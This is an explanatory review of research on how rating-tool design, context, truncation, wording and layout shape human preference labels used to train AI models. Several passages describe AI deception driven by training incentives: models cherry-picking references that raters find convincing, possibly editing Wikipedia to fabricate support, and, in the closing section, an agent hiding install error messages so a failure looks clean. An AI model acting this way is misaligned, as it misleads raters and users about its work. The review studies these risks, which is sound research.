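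Workers who saw no earlier turns rated more replies as relevant and more as useful. Siro and colleagues call this a positivity bias and suggest that these workers had no evidence against the replies. For example, if a user asked for a comedy five messages ago, a worker who can't see that message has no reason to object to a horror film.

The researchers then tried replacing the earlier turns with something shorter. One version showed the first message in which the user stated a preference, and a program found that message by searching for phrases such as "looking for". Another showed a summary of the conversation written by GPT-4, and the third showed GPT-4's statement of what the user wanted. The table gives the workers' agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

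| Shown with the current turn | Relevance | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Some earlier turns | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| All earlier turns | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| User's first stated preference | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Summary by GPT-4 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Statement of the user's need by GPT-4 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Seeing more of the conversation history made workers agree more about relevance. Among the first three conditions, they agreed least about usefulness when they saw the full history, apparently because it could conflict with the user's next message. For example, the system might recommend a film that the user had already mentioned seeing, and the user might then reply that they would watch it. Workers who see only that reply will probably call the recommendation useful, while workers who also see the earlier remark may disagree with each other about whether it was.

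The relevance labels that workers gave with no history matched those given with full history for 61% of replies. The usefulness labels matched for only 15%, below the 33% expected if both groups had picked among the three options at random. These percentages are imprecise because there were only 40 replies. But workers within each condition agreed with one another fairly well, so the history seems to have changed the labels systematically, and carelessness is a poor explanation for the mismatch.

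High agreement is not enough to show that a display works. Showing the user's first stated preference gave the highest agreement on both tasks, but Siro and colleagues had no ratings from the original users to check the labels against, and they warn that the label workers agreed on may not have been the most accurate. This display also suits ReDial unusually well, because its users tend to keep one preference throughout a conversation.

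The workers rated one reply at a time, so the experiment does not directly measure the effect on preference labels. If missing history makes both answers look better by the same amount, the preference between them stays the same. The preference is more likely to change when one answer respects something the user said earlier and the other ignores it, because raters can't see that reason to prefer the first.

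### Context that a model wrote

The two GPT-4 texts were less helpful than the user's own words. Workers said the summaries failed to convey the user's emotions, and the researchers found that GPT-4 sometimes got the order of events wrong. However, GPT-4 had not written the replies the workers were judging.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* describes a search system on the social platform RedNote that lacks that separation, because its raters see an intent analysis by the model they are judging. In one of the project's published examples, a user asked which gate to enter for Baixi, a scenic area at Changbai Mountain, and an earlier version of the model gave directions to a different entrance, the West Slope. If the intent analysis had contained the same mistake, the answer would have matched it, and a rater who didn't know the area might have missed the error.

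The project takes some precautions against this sort of influence. It uses two groups of human raters to calibrate the AI judges that score answers during training. A blind group scores answers after seeing only the query and the answer text. An assisted group also sees the reward system's reasoning and its citations of evidence, which should help it catch plausible-sounding errors. The stated risk is that raters might trust the machine's reasoning too much. Senior experts settle disagreements between the groups.

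This comparison could show how much machine-written material changes human labels, but the paper gives no figures for how often or in which direction the groups differed. Even with such figures, a difference could mean either that the extra material corrected the raters or that it misled them, because the assisted group sees both more information and more of the machine's opinion.

### Cutting the answer itself

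No published experiment appears to have compared the preferences of raters who saw complete answers with those of raters who saw shortened versions of the same answers. None appears to have made this comparison with transcripts of models acting as agents, either. Siro and colleagues removed what came before a reply but left the reply whole.

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues' *WebGPT* (2021) gives a small, accidental example of how cutting answers can affect their scores. WebGPT was OpenAI's version of GPT-3 that could search the web and answer questions with quoted references. The researchers tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Because the test expects short answers, they cut WebGPT's answers to 50 tokens and then deleted any unfinished sentence at the end. This left 74 answers, about 3% of the total, empty. The empty answers contained no false statement,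 so they counted as truthful, though uninformative.

Cutting can also make a good answer look worse. If an accurate answer begins with a general rule and ends with an important exception, cutting off the end makes it misleading. The effect depends on where mistakes and qualifications appear in an answer, so a developer can't correct for it by assuming that shorter displays make raters more generous or more strict.

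Reward models can also miss part of an answer, because they accept only a limited number of tokens. Suppose a rater rejects a long answer because of an error in its last paragraph, but the training pipeline cuts that paragraph from the reward model's input. The reward model is then trained to score the remaining paragraphs lower, even though they may have been fine. No published experiment appears to have measured how much this affects reward models trained on human preferences.

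### Judging claims against quotations

Some tools restrict the rater's view on purpose. Checking a long factual answer from scratch is slow and often needs expertise, so Nakano and colleagues had WebGPT collect passages from web pages as it browsed. Raters then judged whether those passages supported the answer. Fifty-six contractors supplied the project's data, including about 21,500 comparisons that took ten minutes each on average.

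For each answer, a rater read the references and scored how trustworthy the sources were. The rater then marked how well each claim was supported and compared the two answers on several points before giving an overall preference. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. Raters did not have to do their own research. The reward model learned only from the overall preference, with "much better" and "better" merged. The researchers also tried training it to predict some of the other ratings, but this did not noticeably improve its accuracy.

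*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes a stricter rule for GopherCite, a DeepMind system that attaches a quotation to each answer. Raters first decided whether an answer was "plausible", meaning a reasonable reply in a conversation, and then whether it was "supported", meaning that the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They had to mark an answer as unsupported if they knew it was false or needed any further information. Finally, they chose the better answer or declared a tie.

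The rule can reject correct answers. When asked for a town in West Yorkshire, on the River Aire, that is home to a rugby league team, GopherCite correctly answered Castleford. But its quotation mentioned only the rugby team, so the answer was rated plausible but unsupported.

In the project's baselines, ratings depended strongly on the quotation. For 115 factual questions, Menick and colleagues showed raters the same reference answers from an existing dataset and varied only the passage beside them. Raters judged 84% of the answers both plausible and supported when a human annotator had chosen the passage as evidence. The rate fell to 51% when a word-matching formula chose a sentence, to 19% with the first sentence of the article, and to 4% with a random sentence.

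GopherCite's own answers reached 80% on these questions and 67% on a set that called for longer explanations. To get the 80%, the system generated 64 candidates per question and returned the one the reward model scored highest. Without this selection, the rate was 50%. The reward model received the question, the answer and the quotation, but not the rest of the source document. Menick and colleagues chose these inputs to match what the rater saw, whereas in the early robot experiments the reward model and the rater had different inputs. This is sensible because raters who see only the quotation can't supply labels about the rest of the page. It also means that neither the rater nor the reward model can detect when the next paragraph of the page contradicts the quotation.

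A "supported" label therefore means that a person who read the quoted passage found it convincing. It gives little information about whether other sources agree. In one of GopherCite's published examples, the system was asked where wild-caught sockeye salmon comes from. It answered the Pacific off Alaska, and raters marked the answer plausible and supported. The quotation describes "our sockeye salmon" and sounds like a fish seller's advertisement. It is good evidence about that seller's fish, but fishing fleets also catch wild sockeye off Canada and Russia.

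Training can make selective quotation worse. Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure gives models an incentive to "cherry-pick references that they expect labelers to find convincing", even when they do not fairly reflect the evidence. Suppose a model opens five pages about a herbal remedy, and four report that it doesn't work. If the model quotes only the fifth, raters see a well-supported answer, and training rewards the choice of quotation along with the answer. GopherCite's software forced it to copy text exactly, so it could not invent quotations, but it could still choose misleading ones.

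Nakano and colleagues point out that a more capable model, able to fill in web forms, could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference, and that training would probably reinforce this if the model happened to try it. WebGPT could only search and follow links, so it had no direct way to edit pages.

On TruthfulQA, WebGPT gave true answers 75% of the time and did better than the GPT-3 models it started from, but GopherCite showed no improvement in truthfulness. Menick and colleagues explain that the "supported" rating does not distinguish well between what some document says, perhaps about a fictional world, and what is true.

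The rating rules may explain part of the difference. WebGPT's raters scored the reliability of sources, and Nakano and colleagues believe that this, along with filtering by the Bing search engine, taught the model to choose more reliable ones. GopherCite treated whatever pages Google returned as reliable. But the systems also differed in their starting models, search methods and much else, so the comparison is only suggestive. WebGPT's rule also did not always prevent the model from using poor sources. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish leads to success, WebGPT relied on one and replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

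Even so, the restriction has advantages. Nakano and colleagues argue that it is easier to write clear instructions for checking a claim against a passage than for checking whether it is true, which makes labels more consistent. Their raters agreed with the researchers 74% of the time and with one another 73% of the time. A good passage is also enough to answer many factual questions. But it is risky to treat the label as a judgment of truth when the model has chosen all the evidence.

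### Running the code

Some outputs, such as programs, are hard to judge even when the rater can see the full text, because few people can read several hundred lines of code and predict what will happen when it runs. In *BIGCODEARENA*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) built a voting site that runs the code for the voter.

A visitor types a request, and two unnamed models each write a program. The site runs both programs in isolated environments and displays the results, which might be web pages, games, diagrams or plain text. The visitor can click through each result, edit the code and run it again before voting. The site waits until both results are ready before showing either, so differences in loading time can't sway voters, as they may have swayed users of Scale AI's application.

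The site opened in February 2025 and collected 14,123 conversations over five months, covering ten models and ten languages. Visitors came from more than 500 internet addresses, and the researchers also recruited 15 volunteer experts. They analyzed 4,731 votes from conversations that had at least two exchanges and in which the code had been run.

They then asked 15 AI models to predict these votes, choosing between the first program, the second and a tie. Each model judged the programs once from the code alone and once with execution results, such as error logs and screenshots. Thirteen of the 15 became more accurate with the results, by an average of about five percentage points. The most accurate, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, rose from 58.7% to 66.2%. Two versions of another model, InternVL3, got worse, and the larger one fell from 57.3% to 46.8%. Zhuo and colleagues suggest that some models are not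 robust enough to use images and text together.

For the 13 models that improved, the average gain was about 14 points on requests for diagrams but only three on web design. This may be because a screenshot shows nearly everything about a diagram, whereas much of a web page's quality depends on how it works when someone uses it. The AI judges received the user's messages, each model's final answer and the initial screenshots. They could not click on anything or see the earlier answers in the conversation, so even with execution results they saw less than the human voters did.

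These figures do not show how much execution changes human votes. Zhuo and colleagues argue that people need to see code run to judge it reliably, and they cite earlier research in which people misjudged programs they had not run. But they excluded conversations in which nobody ran the code, and their main results do not compare people who voted with execution results with people who voted from the code alone. The site could easily test the effect by withholding the results from randomly chosen voters.

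The AI judges were predicting the choices of people who had seen the programs run, so we would expect them to do better when given some of the same information. The gains therefore don't prove that execution made the judges better at recognising good code. If voters chose an attractive page without noticing that its payment button was broken, a judge with a screenshot might become better at predicting that mistake. Running code lets raters see the outcome more directly, but a few minutes of clicking won't reveal every bug.

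### What raters actually read

Raters may not read everything a display shows them. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded how people read 1,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness data of Bai and colleagues. Their tool blurred all the text except the part under the mouse pointer, so the pointer's path showed roughly what each person read. They recruited 300 people, who each judged ten pairs, and every pair had three raters.

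Raters rarely skipped the start of an answer but skipped more words as it went on. They skipped an average of 22 words in the answer they rejected and 16 in the one they chose. De Langis and colleagues suspect that raters often recognise a weak answer early and stop reading it carefully. Skipping could also cause the rejection, if a rater stops early and misses the best part of the answer. The recordings don't show which explanation is right.

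Raters reread something in 54% of trials. They reread the answer they eventually chose in 38% of trials, compared with 25% for the rejected answer and 26% for the prompt. Among raters who reread anything, 74% read the chosen answer last. They seem to have been checking an answer they already favored rather than reconsidering the other one.

Overall agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha (another measure that corrects for chance) of 0.25. Rereading was more common among raters who agreed with each other, while switching between the two answers was more common among those who disagreed. Raters who disagreed also read slightly more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. Slow reading and repeated switching may be signs of a difficult comparison. The study did not assign raters to read in different ways, so these results don't show that making everyone reread would improve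 the labels.

Raters read almost the same share of the words when they agreed (58%) as when they disagreed (57%), which is some evidence that skimming does not make labels less consistent. But agreement can't reveal mistakes that raters share. If an answer about medication ends with a dangerous dose and all three raters skip the ending, they may all give it the same wrong label.

The method probably affected how people read. Several participants in a pilot study complained that moving the mouse slowed them down, which might have led them to skip more than usual. But the researchers left out the longest tenth of the comparisons, where raters might have skipped more, and time pressure could also increase skipping. A word counted as read only if the pointer stayed on it for at least 160 milliseconds, so the skipped words included some, like "a" and "the", that people take in at a glance.

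Eye tracking avoids the blurred text but requires people to come to a laboratory. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (*OASST-ETC Dataset*, 2025) tracked the eyes of 24 people as they read pairs of answers from OASST1, a public collection of rated conversations. They read the answers one after the other, then chose between them. They could decline a limited number of prompts if they felt they didn't know enough about the subject, an option that would be useful in ordinary rating tools.

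The participants' eyes did not stop on about half of the words. Readers normally take in many short or predictable words without looking directly at them, so this doesn't mean the participants missed half of the content. The answers averaged only 58 words, so the study provides little evidence about how people read long reports or agent transcripts.

Participants in the eye-tracking study spent slightly more time per word on rejected answers than on preferred ones. This seems to conflict with the mouse-tracking result, in which raters skipped more of the answers they rejected. Both could be true if people slow down at a confusing passage and then skip what follows. The studies also defined rejection differently. De Langis and colleagues used each reader's own choice, while Lopez-Cardona and colleagues used the labels in OASST1, which other people had supplied. The preferred answers in the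 eye-tracking study were also longer, and people may spend less time per word on longer texts. However, the difference in reading time persisted in the 107 pairs where the participants' choices were unanimous.

Neither study tested whether the unread text would have changed anyone's mind. To find out, researchers could take pairs of answers and place the same serious error near the beginning for some raters and near the end for others. If raters caught the error less often near the end, showing them the full text would not be enough, because part of the problem would be how people read.

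## Do the question, the rating scale and the layout change the label?

In the photo example, the rating tool might ask which report is better, which clean-up the user would want, or how good each attempt is on a scale from 1 to 7. It might show the reports side by side or one above the other. Survey researchers have long known that small choices like these change people's answers. Several experiments have tested whether they also change the labels used to train AI models, and a few have also compared the models trained on those labels.

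### Five versions of one task

*Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) was apparently the first paper to show clearly that the design of a labelling tool affects the models trained on its labels. The title is the researchers' term for how the method of collecting labels affects the labels and the performance and predictions of models trained on them.

The raters marked tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Each label applies to a single item, which makes it simpler than a preference label. The researchers recruited 917 people in the United States and randomly assigned each to one of five versions of the tool. Every version covered the same 3,000 tweets, with three raters per tweet. The table gives the share of labels that marked a tweet as offensive or hateful.

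| Version of the tool | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

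The single screen produced the lowest rates of both labels. Kern and colleagues suspect that this version is also the most common in practice, because it needs the fewest clicks. Raters may have ticked one box and moved on, or seeing both categories together may have made them draw too sharp a line between the two. In the last two versions, raters went through up to 50 tweets twice and used each label less often when it came in the second pass, possibly because of fatigue. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The researchers write that they should have included a version with the buttons in reverse order.

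The size of such effects is hard to predict. In an earlier experiment by several of the same researchers, raters marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. The figures in the table are 29.6% and 28.2%, a much smaller difference in the same direction.

The researchers then trained a small language model, BERT, on the labels from each version and compared the models' predictions on tweets held back from training. For offensive language, the four models trained on multi-screen labels agreed closely with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 to 0.90. The single-screen model agreed less with them, at 0.68 to 0.75. The raters' majority labels showed the same pattern much more weakly, with alphas of 0.70 to 0.74 among the four multi-screen versions and 0.63 to 0.66 between those and the single-screen version. Training on thousands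 of labels seems to have removed much of the random disagreement and made the effect of the single screen clearer.

For hate speech, no version stood apart in this way. The researchers also didn't train a second model on new labels from the same version, so it is unclear how much two such models would differ anyway. The differences between models trained on different versions barely showed up in their accuracy. On a test set that combined all five versions, the offensive-language models scored between 0.77 and 0.80 on a measure where chance is 0.5, and no version was clearly the best.

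### A new interface and a new task

*A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023) examined a task closer to RLHF. Six trained raters at Google chose the best of five summaries of a web article. The researchers then gave them a new interface meant to be easier to read. Clicking a word highlighted it throughout the article and the summaries, so that raters could check the overlap quickly. Average agreement between pairs of raters fell from a kappa of 0.59 to 0.46.

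The highlighting may not have caused the drop in agreement, because the task changed along with the interface. Raters now selected and ranked as many good summaries as they liked, which takes more thought than picking one. They had also used the old interface for six months and had never used the new one. Agreement over the last 100 annotations was 0.52, so almost half of the drop had disappeared with practice. Raters also seem to have worked on separate batches of articles in the two interfaces. Gooding and colleagues say they can't identify the main cause.

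According to the usage records, one rater never highlighted anything, while another highlighted 509 words. The rater who never highlighted was the only one whose average agreement with the others didn't fall. Highlighting may have drawn people's attention to different things, but that rater's agreement was also the lowest of the six to begin with, so it had the least room to fall. All six raters, including the one who never used highlighting, told the researchers it was useful. The researchers suspect that people may praise a new tool to please their employer.

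The study shows that experienced raters' agreement can shift when a team updates its tool, but it doesn't estimate the effect of the interface alone. An experiment could estimate that effect by combining each interface with each task and giving raters equal practice on all four combinations.

### Ratings and choices

Some developers ask raters to choose between two answers. Others ask raters to score each answer, then infer the preference from the scores. If raters had a fixed opinion of each answer, the two methods would mostly give the same winner.

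*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) compared scoring with direct choice on the same 720 pairs of answers, taken from the data of Bai and colleagues. The raters were 33 people on a graduate computer science course, and two of them judged each pair. Both rated each answer from 1 to 5 and, at a different time and in a different order, chose between the answers or declared no preference. Raters agreed with each other about equally in the two formats, with a kappa of 0.38 for preferences inferred from scores and 0.40 for direct choices. This counts against the common belief that choosing is more reliable than scoring.

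Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, made a similar comparison with a scale from 1 to 7, using answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. They report that the two formats disagreed on about 60% of pairs, compared with 40% in the other study. Separating ties from reversals explains most of the difference.

| Result of the two formats | Dsouza and Kovatchev | Bansal and colleagues |
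|---|---|---|
| Same result | 60% | 41% |
| A winner in one, a tie in the other | 28% | 45% |
| Opposite winners | 12% | 14% |

Outright reversals were about equally common in both studies. Ties were frequent on the seven-point scale because raters scored most answers above the middle and often gave the maximum, so two good answers could easily get the same score. In Bansal and colleagues' human-labelled data, a pipeline that drops ties would lose 41% of the pairs with ratings but 31% with direct choices. The format therefore affects which comparisons the reward model learns from, even when it doesn't change which answer is preferred.

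Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that scoring and choosing may measure different things, noting that the pairs on which raters strongly disagreed were mostly different in the two formats. But with only two raters per pair, chance alone could move many pairs in and out of that group. Neither study had people repeat the same format, so we don't know how often their answers would have changed anyway. In the small repeat experiment described earlier, raters picked the same side only 68% of the time. That experiment used different material and options, but it suggests that ordinary inconsistency accounts for much of the disagreement between formats.

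Still, people sometimes explain their judgments differently in the two formats. In one published example from Bansal and colleagues, raters who compared two answers preferred the more detailed one and found the other dull. Raters who scored the answers separately marked the detailed one down for being dense and ignoring part of the instructions.

The researchers also tested whether the labeling format affects results after training. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo label a large set of answers in both formats and trained a reward model on each set. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 answers from Alpaca, and people judged its picks against answers from an older OpenAI model. When people chose directly between answers, Alpaca's won 33.9% of the time when picked at random, 39.2% when picked by the model trained on ratings, and 45.1% when picked by the model trained on choices. When people instead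 scored the answers, the gains over random picks were 5.0 points for the ratings model and 4.3 for the choices model.

The researchers interpret this as each model doing better on the test that matches its training format. Their evidence for half of that claim is weak, because a 0.7-point difference over 553 prompts could easily be chance. The larger gap is less likely to be chance, and it disappeared when people scored responses instead of choosing between them. A developer who uses direct choices for both training and testing may therefore see more progress than a test with ratings would show.

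### Position and speed in a code editor

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is an extension for the editor Visual Studio Code that collects preferences while people program. It shows two code completions from different models, one above the other. Pressing Tab inserts the top one and Shift+Tab inserts the bottom one, and either action counts as a vote. Over three months, it gathered 11,604 votes from 1,642 users.

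The top suggestion won 86% of the votes. Chi and colleagues checked whether people were pressing the easier key out of habit. Users took a median of six seconds to accept the top suggestion and nine to accept the bottom one, so the researchers concluded that the choice was not automatic. But a programmer could spend six seconds reading only the top suggestion and accept it because it was good enough. The vote would then show only that the programmer found the code acceptable, since they never compared it with the bottom suggestion.

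The researchers randomised the order, so neither model benefits from position overall, but the votes still carry much less information about which model programmers prefer. Suppose programmers would choose model A's code over model B's 60% of the time if position had no effect. If the top position wins 86% of votes between equally good suggestions, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that A will win 90% of the time from the top and 20% from the bottom, or 55% overall. A's lead over B shrinks from 20 points to 10, and detecting the smaller lead takes about four times as many votes.

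Position effects also differ between tools. Some Arena voters favored the left answer, while people in the text and speech experiment favored the second. A correction estimated on one layout may therefore be wrong for another.

Speed affected whether people voted. The extension shows the two suggestions only when both are ready, and the longer users waited, the less likely they were to accept one. The votes therefore over-represent cases where both models were fast. The researchers cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds by pairing faster models more often.

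Among the votes people did cast, slower models did slightly worse (regression weight −0.17, 95% interval −0.33 to 0). Users saw both suggestions at the same moment, so they can't have been reacting to one model's delay. If the effect is real, it must come from something else about the slower models' code. The opposite pattern in Scale AI's data, where slower answers tended to win, should therefore be read cautiously, because delay can have a regression weight even when users can't notice it.

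### What is the rater scoring?

A question can also be open to more than one reading. When Christiano and colleagues showed raters two clips of a robot or a game, their formula assumed that people prefer the clip in which more reward is earned. Researchers call that sum the partial return. But a rater might instead prefer the clip that shows better decisions, even if they haven't paid off by the time it ends. A measure called regret captures this second reading:

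regret = best possible total from the start − (partial return + best possible score after the clip)

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a driving game in which each move subtracts 1 point, each coin adds 1, and reaching the destination adds 50. In an invented example with these rules, the van starts five moves from its destination. In one clip, it drives three moves the wrong way and picks up the only two coins. In the other, it drives three moves straight toward the destination.

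| | Detour for coins | Direct route |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 |
| Best possible score after the clip | 50 − 8 = 42 | 50 − 2 = 48 |
| Best possible total | 41 | 45 |
| Regret | 4 | 0 |

Partial return favors the detour and regret favors the direct route. If a rater chooses the direct route because it is wiser, but the training formula is based on partial return, the reward model is fitted as if something inside the clip explained the choice. It may then give coins a negative reward.

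Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's answers fit the formula, whereas researchers usually look for a formula that describes people better. They taught participants the game's scoring rules so that the researchers could calculate which clip was favored by each of two measures, partial return and regret. They then tested three interventions. The first displayed the calculated partial return or regret beside each clip. The second trained people to work out one of these measures and use it. The third changed only the wording of the question. The table shows how often the labels matched the measure the researchers were aiming for.

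| Intervention | Target | Control group | Treated group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Train the raters | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Reword the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Displaying the quantity had the largest effect, but an ordinary rating tool couldn't do this, because that requires knowing in advance what the rater values. Training is more practical, but the trained groups also answered a new question, such as "which path has the highest score so far?", so the results combine the effects of training and wording.

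When only the wording of the question changed, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people toward partial return, but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not clearly move them toward regret. The second question could add little, because people asked only "Which path do you prefer?" already matched regret about 70% of the time. Without further instruction, they mostly considered what would happen after the clip ended. Christiano and colleagues had told their raters to judge only events they witnessed in the clip, which pushes people toward partial return and so toward the formula.

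Other attempts failed at least partly. Training people on the driving game before they labelled clips from a different game, set in space, still moved them toward partial return, from 60% to 86%, but did not move them toward regret. Those who had learned to calculate regret found it harder to concentrate, and the researchers suspect fatigue. In a version of the driving game with tunnels that led to random places, neither of two rewordings of the question shifted labels significantly toward its target, and one shifted them toward the wrong measure.

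Labels that fit the formula more closely also didn't always lead to better training. People trained on partial return gave labels that matched it well, but the reward functions learned from those labels performed worse than those learned from the control group's labels. The researchers think this is because the game's rewards are hard to recover from partial-return labels.

All these figures are rough. Outside the first experiment, each group had only nine or ten people, who gave about 50 labels each, and the significance tests used the number of labels as the sample size rather than the number of people. In the rewording experiment, the researchers excluded 33 of 60 participants, mostly for failing checks on whether they understood the game and were paying attention.

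The trained raters also reported how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The average was 6.3 for regret but only 4.2 for partial return, so some raters were applying a rule they doubted. In Coyne's terms, this is acceptable if raters are standing in for the designers, but the training makes the labels weaker evidence of what the raters themselves want.

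### Do raters have a preference to report?

Unlike the people in the driving experiments, raters who compare two chatbot answers have no scoring rules to consult, and they may have no settled preference when the answers are close.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly people hold these preferences. The study used a method from psychology called choice blindness, in which an experimenter secretly swaps what a person chose for what they rejected. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and explained their choices. On four trials each, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected. Participants detected 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 detected none.

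Many then defended the answer they had not chosen. One person compared explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose one about the planet Venus. After the swap, they praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it says Lucifer is a planet.

Wu connects this to a long-standing view in psychology that people often construct a preference when asked for one, instead of retrieving one they already hold. In a classic experiment that Wu cites, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. They explained their choices by differences that did not exist, and nobody mentioned position. On this view, the wording and layout of a rating tool help produce the preference, and for some comparisons there is no underlying preference that would make a label right or wrong.

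The swap experiment supports only part of this argument. Participants clicked on their choice before the swap, so an ordinary pipeline would have stored their actual choice. The explanation page showed one answer without the other, which made the task partly a test of memory for unfamiliar text. Some people may have noticed the swap and said nothing, since 40% showed some awareness of it and some explanations drew on the answer the person had originally chosen. Wu also didn't ask people to repeat the same comparisons, which would have tested more directly whether their preferences were stable.

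The result casts more doubt on a common safeguard, asking raters to explain their choices in order to catch careless ones. People's explanations for answers they had rejected were as long as those for answers they had chosen and took about the same time to write, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence that a rater had a reason when choosing.

Replacing people with AI judges doesn't remove the problem. Wu told 15 language models, in a neutral tone, that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always objected, while the other six accepted the claim 4% to 33% of the time. When Wu explicitly pressed the models to change their minds, the median model gave in 91% of the time, counting only the 13 models for which the comparison was clean.

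### What averaging can and cannot remove

The usual reply to this evidence is that individual labels can be unreliable, but a large number of them together still show what raters prefer. Suppose 80% of raters would prefer answer A, but a random 10% of labels are reversed. A's share of the labels becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. A keeps its majority as long as fewer than half of the labels are reversed.

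Wu's experiments with reward models partly support this. Randomly reversing 10% of the labels lowered a reward model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. The gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster. For a small model, it halved when 16% of labels were wrong, and for a larger one, at 33%. The formula predicts some shrinkage, since mixed labels imply a weaker preference. But when the reward models picked the best of several answers, their picks also got steadily worse as the share of reversed labels rose, and at 50% they were no better than random.

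Wu objects that real errors are not spread evenly, because people are least sure about close pairs. In another test, reversing the 30% of labels with the smallest score gaps erased nearly everything the reward model had learned, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. This test overstates the harm from indecision because Wu reversed every label in the group, whereas raters with no preference would still pick the better answer about half the time. It more closely resembles a case where something leads all raters to pick the worse answer whenever two answers are close.

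The display could cause such a push, and averaging can't remove it. If each rater independently has a 60% chance of picking the better of two answers, that answer has a lead of 0.41 in the Bradley-Terry formula. If the layout then gives the worse answer a bonus of 0.61 with every rater, the chance falls to 45%. The table shows how often a majority vote picks the better answer in each case.

| Number of raters | Random error only | Random error and shared bias |
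|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 9 | 73% | 38% |
| 25 | 85% | 31% |
| 101 | 98% | 16% |

More raters bring the vote closer to the truth when their errors are only random, but with the shared bias they make the wrong result more certain. The same holds for average scores. If b is the shared bias and σ is the spread of individual errors, the expected squared error of an average over n raters is b² + σ²/n. Adding raters shrinks only the second term. For a bias of 8 points and a spread of 20, the typical error falls from 21.5 points with one rater to 8.2 with a hundred, but can never go below 8.

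Gooding and colleagues note that taking the majority vote of three raters raised agreement from 72% to 77% in the summarization project of Stiennon and colleagues. Stiennon's team still collected mostly one label per comparison, because they preferred to cover more comparisons. A reward model also averages across comparisons, which may be why the BERT models trained on multi-screen labels agreed with one another better than the labels did. If every label comes from one layout, neither kind of averaging removes a bias caused by that layout.

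Varying the display between raters can reduce a bias they all share, which adding more raters can't do. If one model's code always came first in Copilot Arena, its position would create a large shared bias. Randomising the order turns that bias into random error, which more votes can reduce. Kern and colleagues recommend varying the structure of the task for similar reasons.

This works well for position because the two orders bias raters in opposite directions and neither order is the right one. Wording is different because if half the raters in the driving game answer a question about immediate outcomes and half answer one about decision-making, the combined labels correspond to neither question. The developer still has to decide which question raters should answer.

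## What does training reward when raters judge from a partial view?

Even careful raters with a clear question and a neutral layout may see only part of what a model did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this case mathematically, under assumptions that otherwise mostly favor RLHF, including unlimited labels and raters who reason sensibly about what they see. It finds that standard RLHF still trains the policy to do work that looks good to the rater. Such a policy may hide its failures or spend effort proving that nothing went wrong.

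### From a partial view to a score

In the model, the policy produces a trajectory τ with a true value G(τ), which is what the trajectory would be worth to a rater who knew everything about it. The rating tool turns the trajectory into a view O(τ), such as a log file. The rater then considers what might have happened, giving each possible trajectory τ′ a probability B(τ′ | O(τ)). The rater's estimate of the value is the average over these possibilities:

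G_obs(τ) = Σ B(τ′ | O(τ)) × G(τ′)

This is the observation return, the value a rater would expect a trajectory to have, given only what the rater saw of it. The rater compares two trajectories by their observation returns, which take the place of the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula. With unlimited labels, a reward model can match the resulting probabilities exactly. If P is the probability that the rater prefers A to B, rearranging the formula shows what scores the reward model must learn:

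r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P)) = G_obs(A) − G_obs(B)

The learned score is therefore the observation return plus a constant that doesn't affect training. Standard RLHF treats each label as a judgment of the whole trajectory, including the parts the rater couldn't see. It then trains the policy to raise the average score, which raises the average observation return. Lang and colleagues argue that the same holds for direct preference optimization.

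If the view shows everything that matters, as with the poem about a goldfish, the rater knows which trajectory occurred and the observation return equals the true value. The two can differ when several trajectories produce the same view.

### Hiding a failed install

In the paper's main example, an agent installs graphics software by typing commands, and the rater reads the resulting log. The agent can discard any error messages by adding a few characters to a command. The numbers here are simpler than the paper's, but the example works the same way.

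Suppose the install succeeds half the time. A hidden failure is worse than a visible one, because the user doesn't know the software is missing. Not attempting the install is slightly better than failing, because it leaves the computer unchanged.

| What happened | What the log shows | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install succeeded | Success message | 6 | 6 |
| Install failed, errors shown | Error message | 0 | 0 |
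| Install failed, errors hidden | Nothing | −4 | 1 − 5p |
| No attempt | Nothing | 1 | 1 − 5p |

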